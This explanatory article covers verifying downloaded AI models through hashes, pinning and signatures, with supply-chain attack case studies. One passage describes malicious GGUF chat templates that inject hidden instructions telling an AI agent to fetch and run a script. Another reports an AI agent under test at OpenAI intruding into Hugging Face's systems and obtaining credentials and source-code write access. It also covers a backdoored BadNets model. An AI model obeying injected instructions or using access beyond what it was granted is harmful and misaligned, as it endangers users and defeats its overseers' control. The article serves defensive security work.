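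A scanner looks for known signs of malicious content, so it can stop a dangerous file even when every hash matches. It does not establish whether the file is the one the publisher uploaded, and an attacker who alters only the numbers in a safetensors file adds no code for it to find. Scanners also miss some malicious code. Researchers found six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a library for building and training models, and Skops, a library for saving and loading them. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. They then showed that an attacker could distribute models exploiting the flaws on Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them.

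## How do attackers gain the power to change a model repository?

To replace a model and its hash together, an attacker needs write access to the repository, which they can get in several ways. A publisher may leak a password, or delete an account whose name other people's software still uses. Sometimes the publisher is the attacker. An intruder who gained enough access to the hub's systems could change any repository on it. Attackers have used some of these methods against real users, while researchers have only demonstrated others. In almost every case, a hash check against the same repository would pass.

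### Leaked access tokens

Publishers usually upload models with a program that uses an access token to identify the publisher to the hub. A token is a string of characters that works like a password, so anyone who has it can use it. Some tokens allow only reading, and others also allow writing. Developers sometimes paste a token into a script and forget to remove it before publishing the script.

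In November 2023, the security company Lasso Security searched public files on GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed API tokens. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that the company found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the users whose tokens were exposed, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could change an organisation's repositories. The other 578 could presumably change only their personal repositories. The organisations whose repositories Lasso could change included Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience Workshop, which publish the Llama, Pythia and Bloom models.

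As a demonstration, Lasso created a repository called "test" under Meta's name on the hub. Lanyado did not report that Lasso or anyone else had altered an existing model. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them.

If a thief had used one of those tokens to replace the Llama weights, `hf cache verify` would have reported success. The history would have shown a new commit from the token's owner, a legitimate member of the organisation. Only someone who knew the owner had not made that commit could have recognised it as false.

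An automatic signature from the hub would have the same limitation. Some package registries, which distribute software libraries much as model hubs distribute models, sign every uploaded file. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Several registries now offer "trusted publishing", which replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials for an automated build system. If such a credential leaks, it soon stops working, which removes most of the danger that Lasso found. However, an attacker who takes over the build system itself can still publish a malicious release.

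Attackers can also steal tokens that publishers never put in public code. Hugging Face lets users host small web applications, called Spaces, and store their passwords and tokens as "secrets". In May 2024, the company disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and suspected that an intruder had read some of the secrets. It revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens stored there and advised users to replace any others. The company did not report any altered models, but if any of the exposed tokens had write access, the intruder could have used them to change their owners' repositories.

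An attacker could gain influence over many repositories at once by impersonating an automated service that their owners trust. Hugging Face runs a bot that converts older weight files to safetensors and offers the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers built a malicious model that let them impersonate this bot. An attacker could have used the same method to send pull requests to any repository whose owner trusted the bot, and replace users' models that way. Checking the hash would have done little to help an owner review such a request, because a legitimate conversion also produces a different file with a different hash.

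### Abandoned names

Software usually requests a model by name, in the form Author/ModelName. When a publisher deletes its account on Hugging Face, somebody else can register the author name and upload a different model under the old name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) studied this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

In one example, a fictional company called DentalAI publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, so their developers learn that something has changed. If another company instead buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Programs keep working without any changes, which makes the danger harder to notice. But if DentalAI's old account is later deleted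 and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same programs start downloading the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers pick a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on the cloud provider's computers. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On Vertex AI, some of these models had a green check mark, meaning Google had verified that customers could deploy them. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access. When they deployed the models, they gained control of the environments running them. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint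 serving the model.

Saraf and Balassiano also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and references to reusable names in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub. For these they showed only that an attack was possible. They reported no victims, and they removed the malicious code from their own test models. After they notified Google in February 2025, it began scanning Vertex AI's catalogue daily and blocking the deployment of models with missing authors. That protects Vertex AI's customers, but in their work, published in September 2025, the researchers wrote that the risk still existed.

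When an attacker re-registers a publisher's name, a same-repository hash check gives no warning because the model and its hashes both come from the attacker's new repository. That repository lacks the publisher's old commits, which would still be there if the attacker had used a stolen token. An attentive user might notice that a supposedly well-established model has only a few recent commits.

A commit identifier saved from the original repository would prevent the substitution. The new repository doesn't contain that commit, so the download would fail. If the attacker copied the original history to make the download succeed, the user would get the original files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit for this reason. They also suggest keeping a checked copy of important models in storage that the user controls.

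### Malicious owners

An attacker who owns the repository can change it without stealing a token. In November 2026, the security project malspark reported malicious models in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and usually a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that do not appear in the chat window.

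Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person may download a file several times or never run it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. There may also be more than five malicious models on the hub, because the scan looked for harmful templates and hidden data and would not have revealed a model whose owner had trained it to misbehave.

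Three of the models came from an account called timdedid and were identical files. If the user's message contained the phrase "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

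The other account, Mir2k, published two models and changed them after people had started downloading them. Both files contained a Windows trojan after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models ignore data there, so the models worked normally. The templates were harmless when Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The new templates contained instructions for the model to begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the trojan. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

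A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights. Each time Mir2k replaced the template, the file's SHA-256 hash changed, and the hub recorded the new hash in its pointer, as it would for any upload. A user who downloaded the new version and checked it against the hub would have found a match. The next table compares this check with one that uses a hash the user saved on November 25, before either update.

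| Version of a Mir2k file | Contains the trojan? | Template prompts the user to run it? | Matches the hub's hash for that version? | Matches the hash saved on November 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original upload | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First update, November 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second update, November 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking against the saved hash would have revealed both updates, but the original file, which already contained the trojan, would have passed. Mir2k was malicious from the start, so no earlier version of either model was safe to return to. Pinning a version protects a user from later changes only if the pinned version was good. Cornelißen therefore recommends recording the commit and hash of a version that someone has examined, and examining every new version.

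A hash can also help identify a known malicious file. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Cornelißen found another timdedid model on Ollama, a separate service for running and sharing models. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis, which showed that it was the same malware. Cornelißen established this from Ollama's manifest alone, without downloading the model.

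Düzgün released gguf-radar, a tool that removes the harmful template and hidden data and rebuilds the file without changing the weights. The cleaned file's hash doesn't match the published hash, so a comparison with the hub would reject the cleaned file and accept the infected one.

Half of Mir2k's method does not work on models in the safetensors format, because the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data after the weights. These models can still have harmful chat templates. Publishers usually store the template in a separate file, which a manifest that lists only the weights would not cover.

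The hub's own scans did not stop these uploads. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the live files. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the hub scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, and many language models are larger.

### Imitation repositories

An attacker who cannot change a well-known publisher's repository may create a similar one and hope that people confuse the two. The attacker has write access to the new repository from the start.

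On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that successfully imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and kept the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file from it. On Windows, running the file installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

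The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked auto-generated. The true number of victims is unknown and may be far below 244,000, but the inflated numbers probably still attracted some real users by putting the repository at the top of the list.

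The attacker's Python script, loader.py, contained a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()` that fetched a command from a public web page and ran it, without calculating a checksum. The name could have reassured a developer skimming the code. The example also shows why a user should not run a verification script from the repository they are trying to verify, since whoever controls the repository can make the script do anything.

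All the files in the imitation could have matched their hashes on the hub, because nobody had tampered with them after the attacker uploaded them. Saving the hash of loader.py or pinning a commit would not have given lasting protection either, because the script got its command from outside the repository. The attacker could change what the script did, including which malware it installed, without changing the script.

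OpenAI's own hashes would have been more useful, provided that the user checked every file in the folder. If an imitator copies a publisher's weights exactly, the copies match the publisher's hashes. The malicious script would not be in the publisher's manifest, so a program that checks only listed files would miss it. The check has to reject any unlisted file, as `hf cache verify` does with `--fail-on-extra-files`.

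Mir2k may have been preparing similar imitations. ThreatRoundup reports that the account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other publishers to release. Cornelißen cites the example of Qwen4-27B, a name that follows the pattern of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face would still have shown Mir2k as the author, but people who searched only for the model's name might not have noticed.

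### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

All the attacks so far affected particular accounts or names, but an intruder who controlled the hub could replace any publisher's model. No public evidence shows that this has happened at Hugging Face, though an intruder got into some of the company's internal systems in July 2026.

The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing. It was active from July 9 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days later. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face acknowledged unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It said it had also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles) and found them clean.

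The company released more detail on July 27 in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggested they were connected with tests of AI systems' hacking skills. The first announcement had reported no evidence of tampering. The summary was firmer, stating that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

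Hugging Face's later account also confirmed that the agent had gained write access to source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to its automated build instructions. It also found that the published packages and container images matched their expected digests.

Write access to source code could be more dangerous than write access to one model. If an attacker released an altered version of Hugging Face's huggingface_hub library, that version could fetch a malicious model and report that all the checksums matched. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had done this, but the possibility is why it checked its packages as well as its models.

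Many users' software would not have detected an altered package. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers, the programs developers use to install software libraries, by simulating a compromised repository that inserted malicious code into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lockfiles, which record the packages a project depends on, in a way that detected tampering by default. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Ryan did not test model hubs, but an ordinary `hf download` over a plain web connection has a similar weakness.

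### What makes the digest comparison trustworthy?

Hugging Face's comparison, like any hash check, is only as reliable as the source of the expected digests. noze does not report what that source was. If Hugging Face had recorded the digests before July 9 and kept them where the agent could not change them, a match would be strong evidence that the old packages were unaltered. It would be much weaker evidence if the agent could have changed the digests too.

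If somebody alters the source code before the build, the build system calculates a digest that matches the altered package, so comparing digests cannot reveal the change, but reviewing the commits can. A package that Hugging Face released during the intrusion would have no older digest to compare against. The company would need to rebuild it from reviewed source code, preferably on a computer that the agent had never reached, and compare the two packages. This works only if the build produces exactly the same bytes each time.

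Outsiders can check some of these findings themselves. Many developers have old copies of the packages, or lockfiles with their hashes, which the agent could not have changed through Hugging Face's systems. If somebody had replaced an old release, its hash would no longer match those records. Developers who copied the public source code before July 9 also have the old commit identifiers, which would differ from the current ones if the history had been rewritten. noze observed that no independent forensic investigators had confirmed Hugging Face's findings when the company published the timeline. The company's account was detailed, and it had good reason to look hard for tampering, but it was reporting on its own systems.

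The finding about public models is harder to confirm in the same way, because the hub hosts millions of repositories and honest publishers update them constantly. Rehashing every stored file would reveal any file that no longer matched its pointer, but not one whose pointer the intruder had also changed. A user who saved a model's commit identifier before July 9 can fetch that commit with Git and Git LFS to find out whether the intruder changed the model.

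## What changes when the expected hash comes from somewhere else?

If a user saved a model's hash before an attack, the attacker cannot change that copy by editing the repository. Checking a downloaded model against such a hash is called out-of-band verification, because the expected hash reaches the user by a separate route. The check can detect a malicious replacement, but only if the attacker does not control that route.

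### The independence condition

Suppose the expected hash comes from a source outside the repository, and an attacker replaces the genuine file in the repository. A user who downloads the replacement and compares its hash with the expected one will see a mismatch. To prevent this, the attacker would have to change the hash at the outside source, direct the user to a different source, or find another file with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256. The check therefore protects against an attacker only if that attacker cannot change the expected hash or redirect the user.

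The condition depends on the attacker as well as the source. A hash on the publisher's website may be out of reach for someone who has stolen the publisher's hub password, but not for a dishonest colleague who runs the website. The chance that an attacker controls both places is:

> *P*(repository and source) = *P*(repository) × *P*(source, given the repository)

If the hash is in the model repository, an attacker who can change the model can also change the hash, so the hash adds no protection. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance per year of breaking into the repository and a 1% chance of breaking into a separate source for the hash. The chance that they break into both is 1 in 10,000 if the two events are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if the same password opens both.

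The same reasoning appears in the documentation for pip, the standard Python package installer. PyPI, the index pip downloads from, puts a hash in each download address, and pip compares it with the file to catch corruption. According to pip's *Secure installs*, that hash is "not a useful guard against tampering" because it comes from the remote server. In pip's stricter mode, every package must match a hash in a file on the user's own computer.

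### OpenSSH, 2002

An attack on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, shows how hashes from a different source can stay reliable after an attacker alters the files. CERT/CC (2002) reported that an intruder had altered three source-code archives on the project's download server on July 30 or 31. The added code ran when someone compiled the program and could give the intruder control of that person's account. The developers restored the original files on August 1.

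Mirrors were a poor source for comparison. Provos (2002) warned in *OpenSSH Security Advisory* that other servers might have picked up the altered files through normal mirroring. A user who compared the main server's copy with a mirror's could have found two identical malicious files. The year before, CERT/CC had advised comparing checksums from several sources, such as mirrors, but this works only while the mirror still has the old file.

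Older records of the hash were more useful. Edwin Groothuis, whose warning appears in *Trojan horse in OpenSSH 3.4p1 source distribution* (Olsson, 2002), compared the altered archive's MD5 hash, 3ac9bc34…, with the hash in FreeBSD's collection of build instructions, 459c1d02…. The three copies in the archives of Debian, another operating system, all matched FreeBSD's hash. So did a copy that a contributor to the Firewall Wizards mailing list had downloaded on July 17. NetBSD's packaging system checked each download against a SHA-1 hash that NetBSD had stored.

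A mismatch does not show which file is genuine. One reader who commented on the warning first suspected FreeBSD's copy rather than the OpenSSH server. Debian's archives and a file that a stranger had saved two weeks earlier showed that the server's copy was the altered one, because an intruder on that server could not have changed either of them.

### Which sources are independent?

Suppose an attacker replaces a model in April, and a user downloads it in May and compares its hash with one from somewhere else. The table shows whether the comparison would reveal the replacement, assuming the model was genuine in March.

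| Source of the expected hash | Thief of the publisher's hub password | Intruder on the publisher's computer | Dishonest hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in the model repository | No | No | No |
| Publisher's website, separate password | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Paper published in March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second hub, separate password | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Colleague's copy from March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
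| Colleague's copy from May | No | No | Only if the hub altered this user's copy alone |
| Hash the user saved in March | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An expected hash from the publisher's website may be on the same server as the download. For *Towards Usable Checksums*, Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues examined the download pages of 20 popular programs in April 2018, including the VLC media player and the Ubuntu operating system. Nine of the pages listed a checksum kept on the same server as the program, so an intruder there could have changed both. Two served the checksum over plain HTTP by default, and five offered only MD5 or SHA-1. The researchers chose only programs with published checksums or signatures, so the sample does not represent the whole web. They inferred which programs shared a server with their checksums from web and network addresses, which can mislead.

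Two websites on different servers can still share a weakness. *pip*, a thread on the Python-Dev mailing list, discusses a package whose users were supposed to look up its hash in a release announcement. One participant objected that an attacker who could break PyPI's encrypted connections could do the same to the site with the announcement. That is true of such an attacker, but password thieves are much more common, and the announcement would still help against a thief who had access only to PyPI.

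A hash in a published paper is very hard to change because many readers already have copies. However, it covers only the version that existed when the paper was written. If the publisher later corrects the tokenizer, the new file won't match, and the reader will have to find out why.

A second hub helps if the publisher uploads to it separately. If it automatically copies the first hub, it will soon have the attacker's version too, as may have happened with OpenSSH's mirrors. A colleague who downloaded the model before the attack can also provide a genuine hash, but one who downloaded it yesterday probably has the same malicious file. Users rarely know when an attack began, so an older copy is generally better for detecting tampering than a recent one.

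### How can one account defeat several sources?

Publishers often automate their releases, and the automation may have access to every place where users would look for another copy of the hash. In 2026, attackers exploited such access at Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, a popular program that scans software for security flaws.

Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* says that the attackers extracted a privileged access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some, so the attackers still had access. On March 19, they used a service account called aqua-bot to start the project's release automation, and TechNadu reports that it published a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to Wiz's *Trivy supply chain attack*, the malicious program went out through GitHub and the major container image registries. Aqua Security later had to delete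 malicious files from four services.

A cautious user might have checked whether version 0.69.4 on GitHub also appeared on Docker Hub, one of those registries. It did, because the same automation had published both. Different companies with separate security teams run the services, but that didn't help once the attackers controlled an account that could publish to all of them. A model publisher has the same problem if one script uploads the weights to two hubs and then updates a table of hashes on a website.

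Automation can also copy an attacker's hash to a safe place that the attacker can't access. Cherubini and colleagues built a WordPress add-on for publishers who store their downloads on someone else's server. The add-on downloads each linked file, computes its SHA-256 hash and puts the hash in the web page. It normally reuses the stored hash, but the administrator can make it compute a new one. If an attacker has replaced the file by then, the add-on will put the malicious file's hash on the publisher's own website, and visitors' checks will pass. The researchers suggested a safer design in which the add-on warns the administrator when a file has changed.

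Publishers can avoid this by computing the hashes before they upload the model and never recomputing them from the hub's copy. Posting the hashes from an account that the upload script can't use also helps. This is inconvenient, especially for publishers who release new versions weekly, but a thief would then have to steal two sets of credentials.

### Pinning

Users can create an independent source by pinning a model, which means recording its exact version or hash when they first download it. The attacker then cannot change the expected value without breaking into the user's systems.

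Pinning detects changes made after the first download, but it can't show that the first download was safe. A user who had pinned one of Mir2k's original uploads would have kept the trojan. snarky.ca's *How do you verify that PyPI can be trusted?* notes that a saved hash can show that a new download of a Python package matches the earlier one, but that the earlier one may have contained compromised code. Security engineers call this approach "trust on first use".

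Pinning the hash of the first download is still a considerable improvement, because without a pin each download gives an attacker a new opportunity. A company that starts 500 servers a year, each of which fetches the model, is exposed 500 times without a pin and only once with one. It can also take its time examining that first copy, compare it with a colleague's and test it before relying on it.

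To pin every file in a downloaded model, a user can run this command in the model's folder:

```
find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > ~/model-march.sha256
```

The command writes a hash manifest to the user's home folder, outside the model's folder. After a later download, the user runs:

```
sha256sum -c ~/model-march.sha256
```

Checking files against the manifest detects any listed file that has changed or disappeared, but it doesn't detect added files. If malware from a model infects the user's computer, it can also rewrite a manifest stored there, so it is worth keeping a copy on another machine.

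A pin should cover everything the software loads. In pip's strict mode, a user who supplies a hash for one package must supply hashes for all of them, including dependencies. According to pip's documentation, an attacker could otherwise put malicious code in a package without a hash. For the same reason, a pin should also cover a model's tokenizer and Python code.

### Branches, tags and commit identifiers

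Most people who use Hugging Face models in software load them with a function called `from_pretrained`, which downloads the model if necessary. It has an optional setting, `revision`, that determines which version to fetch:

```
name = "jinaai/jina-embeddings-v2-base-en"

AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, revision="main")
AutoModel.from_pretrained(name, revision="v1.0.0")
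AutoModel.from_pretrained(name,
    revision="0f472a4cde0e6e50067b8259a3a74d1110f4f8d8")
```

The first two calls both fetch the newest commit on the "main" branch, as `hf download` does by default.

The third call uses a tag, a name that a publisher attaches to a commit, usually to mark a release. Anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move a tag to a different commit, even though tags look permanent because publishers seldom move them. The last call, which uses an example from Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, gives a full commit identifier. An attacker cannot attach this identifier to different files.

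Attackers have moved tags in practice. In March 2025, an attacker compromised changed-files, a small program that many GitHub projects ran automatically in their builds. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attacker pointed the tags v1 through v45.0.7 to a single malicious commit. A project that had chosen an old version by its tag ran the malicious code and could expose its passwords in public logs. Pinning the old commit identifier would have kept the project on the old code. In the Trivy attack a year later, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags in one repository and all seven in another.

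The change may be undone before anyone notices. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to look for exposed passwords and keys if they had used changed-files during a window of about three and a half days. For a related program, the window was less than two hours. A user who checked the tag the following week could have found it pointing to the right commit again.

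The commit identifier has to be complete. Programmers often shorten it to seven characters, which an attacker could match in about 268 million attempts on average, even fewer than PyTorch's eight digits require.

A pinned commit identifier protects against someone who has stolen the publisher's account, but an ordinary download does not recompute the hashes behind that identifier. A user who also distrusts the hub needs to hash the downloaded files and compare the results with saved values.

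### Bandit's rule B615

Very few projects pin their models. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 popular open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They rated 1,618 (97%) unsafe, 48 partially safe and two safe. The unsafe patterns were omitting the revision and using a branch name or tag as the revision.

These numbers describe code and don't measure attacks. A scan of this kind can't easily distinguish a hospital's production system from a student's abandoned tutorial, where an unpinned model probably does no harm. But only two of the 1,668 projects were safe, so few that careful projects must be missing pins too.

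Hinds and Kammel added a test for the problem to Bandit, a free program that scans Python code for security mistakes. The test, *B615*, first appeared in version 1.8.6. It reports calls that download a model, tokenizer, dataset or single file from Hugging Face without a commit identifier. It flags the first three of the four calls shown above. It also flags a revision that names a pull request, because whoever opened the pull request can change it. Bandit rates the problem as medium severity and classifies it as CWE-494, MITRE's category for downloads without adequate verification.

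B615 is useful because developers can run it automatically with almost no effort, but it checks only how the code specifies a version. A developer could silence the warning by copying the newest commit identifier from the hub without looking at the model, and would then be trusting that first download.

Even a correct pin may not apply to every file. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, lets operators pin a model to a specific revision. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw that made vLLM ignore the pin for some files. With the speech model Kimi-Audio, for example, vLLM loaded the main weights from the pinned commit but took the audio component's weights and configuration from the repository's default version. It also ignored the pin when an operator named a GGUF file directly, and for some models'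 image processors and additional weights.

An attacker with write access could have changed those files, and the operator's records would still have shown the approved revision. The advisory does not report that anyone did. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47155*, vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.22.0. Operators who had also saved SHA-256 hashes of the files on disk could have noticed such a change without knowing about the flaw.

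### What does pinning cost?

A pinned model does not receive updates, which protects the user from an attacker's changes but also delays corrections, such as a repaired tokenizer or the removal of a dangerous script. The user has to watch the repository, examine each new version and decide whether to move the pin. Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, acknowledges that this is more work.

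Nobody can check new weights by reading them, so a reviewer has to test the model's behaviour and ask the publisher, through a separate channel, whether the update is genuine. Users who skip these checks and automatically pin each new commit are no better protected than users who follow "main".

Baseten recommends pinning only when a model comes with its own code, when the user is measuring the model's performance, or when security rules require it. That seems too narrow, since an attacker can change a model's behaviour through the weights alone, and a pin takes one line of code. An unpinned model is reasonable, though, for a quick experiment on a disposable machine.

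Another drawback is that a pinned download fails if the publisher deletes the repository. Baseten, like Saraf and Balassiano, suggests keeping a private copy of the model, either in a private repository on the hub or in separate storage. But the copy takes up space, and somebody has to keep it secure.

### The Caffe Model Zoo, 2017

The Caffe Model Zoo, an early collection of trained models for the neural network program Caffe, kept its hashes and weights in different places. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined how people found and downloaded these models.

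The researchers had trained a traffic-sign detector that worked almost as well as an ordinary one, but usually mistook a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. Testing the model on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the problem. They wanted to know whether an attacker could get such a model into circulation, so they looked at the zoo, which then listed 39 models.

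The zoo's main page was a wiki. Each entry typically linked to a GitHub gist, a small text page that gave the model's name, the address of its weights and their SHA-1 hash. The weights were usually on other servers because they were too large for GitHub. Caffe came with a script that read the gist, downloaded the weights and checked the hash, which Gu and colleagues found encouraging.

An intruder on a weight server could have changed the weights but not the gist, so the script would have reported a mismatch. The check therefore met the independence condition for that attacker. It also protected against someone altering the weights in transit over plain HTTP.

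However, anyone who could edit the wiki could attack users without breaking into the weight server, either by adding a malicious model or by pointing an existing entry to their own gist. If that gist contained the SHA-1 hash of the malicious weights, the script would accept them. The original gist would still hold the genuine hash, but users following the wiki would never see it. The independence condition therefore includes the user's path to the source.

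Gu and colleagues also found that 22 of the zoo's linked gists had no hash, so users of those models had nothing to check the weights against. For another model, Network in Network, the hash in the gist did not match the weights. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

The mismatch was probably accidental. The gist's history showed that its author had updated the hash once, but neither the old nor the new value matched the current weights. The researchers suspected that the author had changed the weights again and forgotten to update the hash. They concluded that users were unlikely to notice tampering even when it made the hash invalid. One model is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and some users may have noticed the mismatch without commenting. Still, anyone who checked the hash would have found the mismatch, and a real attack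 would have looked the same to them.

Malicious models could have spread beyond Caffe, because developers had written programs to convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras and several other systems. A converted file has a different hash from the original, so people using it could not have checked it against the gist.

### How many people check hashes?

Cherubini and colleagues examined the 20 download pages and found that only six explained how to verify a checksum or what it was for. They also surveyed 2,000 internet users in the United States in 2018. About 71% of those who used a computer ran programs from outside official app stores, but only 1.7% reported checking the integrity of these downloads.

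The survey also showed people a checksum and asked what they would do with it. Only 5.2% chose the correct answer, to check that the program was intact, while 18.2% said it would make them doubt the website and look elsewhere. As the researchers noted, people often describe their own security habits inaccurately, so the true rates may differ.

The same group then watched 40 students at two universities in Lausanne, Switzerland, compare hashes. The researchers asked them to download four programs, compute the SHA-256 hash of each and compare it with the one on the web page, and gave them the exact command to type. For the third program, the researchers had changed the middle 44 digits of the hash on the page and left the first ten and last ten alone.

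Fifteen of the 40 students (38%) missed the difference, although the instructions had told them to compare the hashes. In *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification*, Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues (2020) used an eye-tracking camera to analyse where the students looked. Those who noticed the difference typically spent about 16 seconds looking at the computed hash during the other tasks, compared with 4 seconds for those who missed it. Most people paid more attention to the beginning of the hash than to the end. Students who already knew about checksums did no better than the rest, but only 12 of the 40 had that knowledge, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

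This matters most when the expected hash comes from an independent source. An attacker who can't overwrite the hash, and so has a reason to imitate it, may try to make a malicious file whose hash looks similar. Matching the first and last ten digits takes about 2^80 attempts, which is an extremely large amount of computation. Meylan and colleagues thought that matching only the first ten would probably work as well, since most people concentrate on the beginning. That takes about 2^40 attempts, or roughly a trillion, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes with the method that defeats PyTorch's eight-digit check.

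A computer can easily compare all 64 digits, so the researchers wrote a Chrome extension that looked for a checksum on the download page, hashed the downloaded file and displayed the result. It worked on only seven of the 20 pages from the earlier survey, mainly because it could not read checksums stored in separate files.

The extension compared hashes reliably, but many people ignored its warnings. In the laboratory, the students downloaded two more programs, one with a wrong checksum, while the extension was running. Only 40% stopped when the warning appeared. The others most often explained that they always ignore pop-ups on web pages.

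Meylan and colleagues next had 134 participants, again students, use a version of the extension on their own computers for four months. They visited 657,608 web pages, and the extension found apparent checksums on 153 of them (0.02%). On inspection, 43 of these were not checksums. Participants downloaded 17,400 files, and the extension could verify 17. All 17 matched, so the study did not measure how well the extension would catch a real attack.

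When the extension found a checksum, it sometimes asked whether the participant had noticed it. Of 35 responses, 28 were no and three were unsure. Only one person explained the checksum's purpose nearly correctly.

At the end of the study, the researchers asked the participants to install two programs, one of which had a wrong checksum. For 48 participants, the extension deleted the suspicious file and displayed a warning. To get the file anyway, they had to click a link labelled as dangerous. Twelve of the 48 (25%) did not click it. Nearly all of the 69 participants who saw no warning installed the program. Many of those who clicked through said they trusted the university, which had given them the task, so people might be more careful with a file from a stranger.

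None of these studies tested people who download AI models. Such users are probably more comfortable with a command line than the average student, but the unpinned code that Hinds and Kammel found suggests that they don't check much more often. The results support using software that compares the hashes itself and refuses to continue after a mismatch. A script that loads a model can first run `sha256sum -c` on a saved manifest and stop if the command returns an error, so nobody has to read the digits or decide whether to believe a warning.

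## How does signing the hash manifest close the gap?

A hash protects a model if it reaches users by a separate route, but the publisher then has to use that route for every release. A publisher who signs the hash manifest needs the separate route only once, to deliver a public key. Users can then download the model, the manifest and the signature from the same repository. An attacker who can overwrite all three still can't make a valid signature for a new manifest, because that takes the publisher's private key, which is not in the repository.

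### The signature rule

Let *M* be the hash manifest, *σ* the signature and *pk* the publisher's public key. The user applies this rule:

> Accept the model if Verify(*pk*, *M*, *σ*) succeeds and every file matches its entry in *M*.

The first condition shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this manifest. The second repeats the earlier hash comparison for each file. The user needs both because an attacker could pass the first alone by replacing the weights and leaving the genuine manifest and signature in place, or pass the second alone by replacing the weights and rewriting the manifest to match them.

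In ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves, an attacker cannot make a signature without the private key, a secret number *x*. The public key is a point *Q* = *xB* on a curve, where *B* is a fixed, public point. A computer can multiply *B* by *x* almost instantly, but the best published methods for computing *x* from *Q* take about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve.

Let *z* be the hash of the manifest, read as a number. The publisher picks a new random number *k* and computes two values, using arithmetic modulo a fixed prime:

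> *r* = the first coordinate of *kB*
>
> *s* = (*z* + *rx*) / *k*

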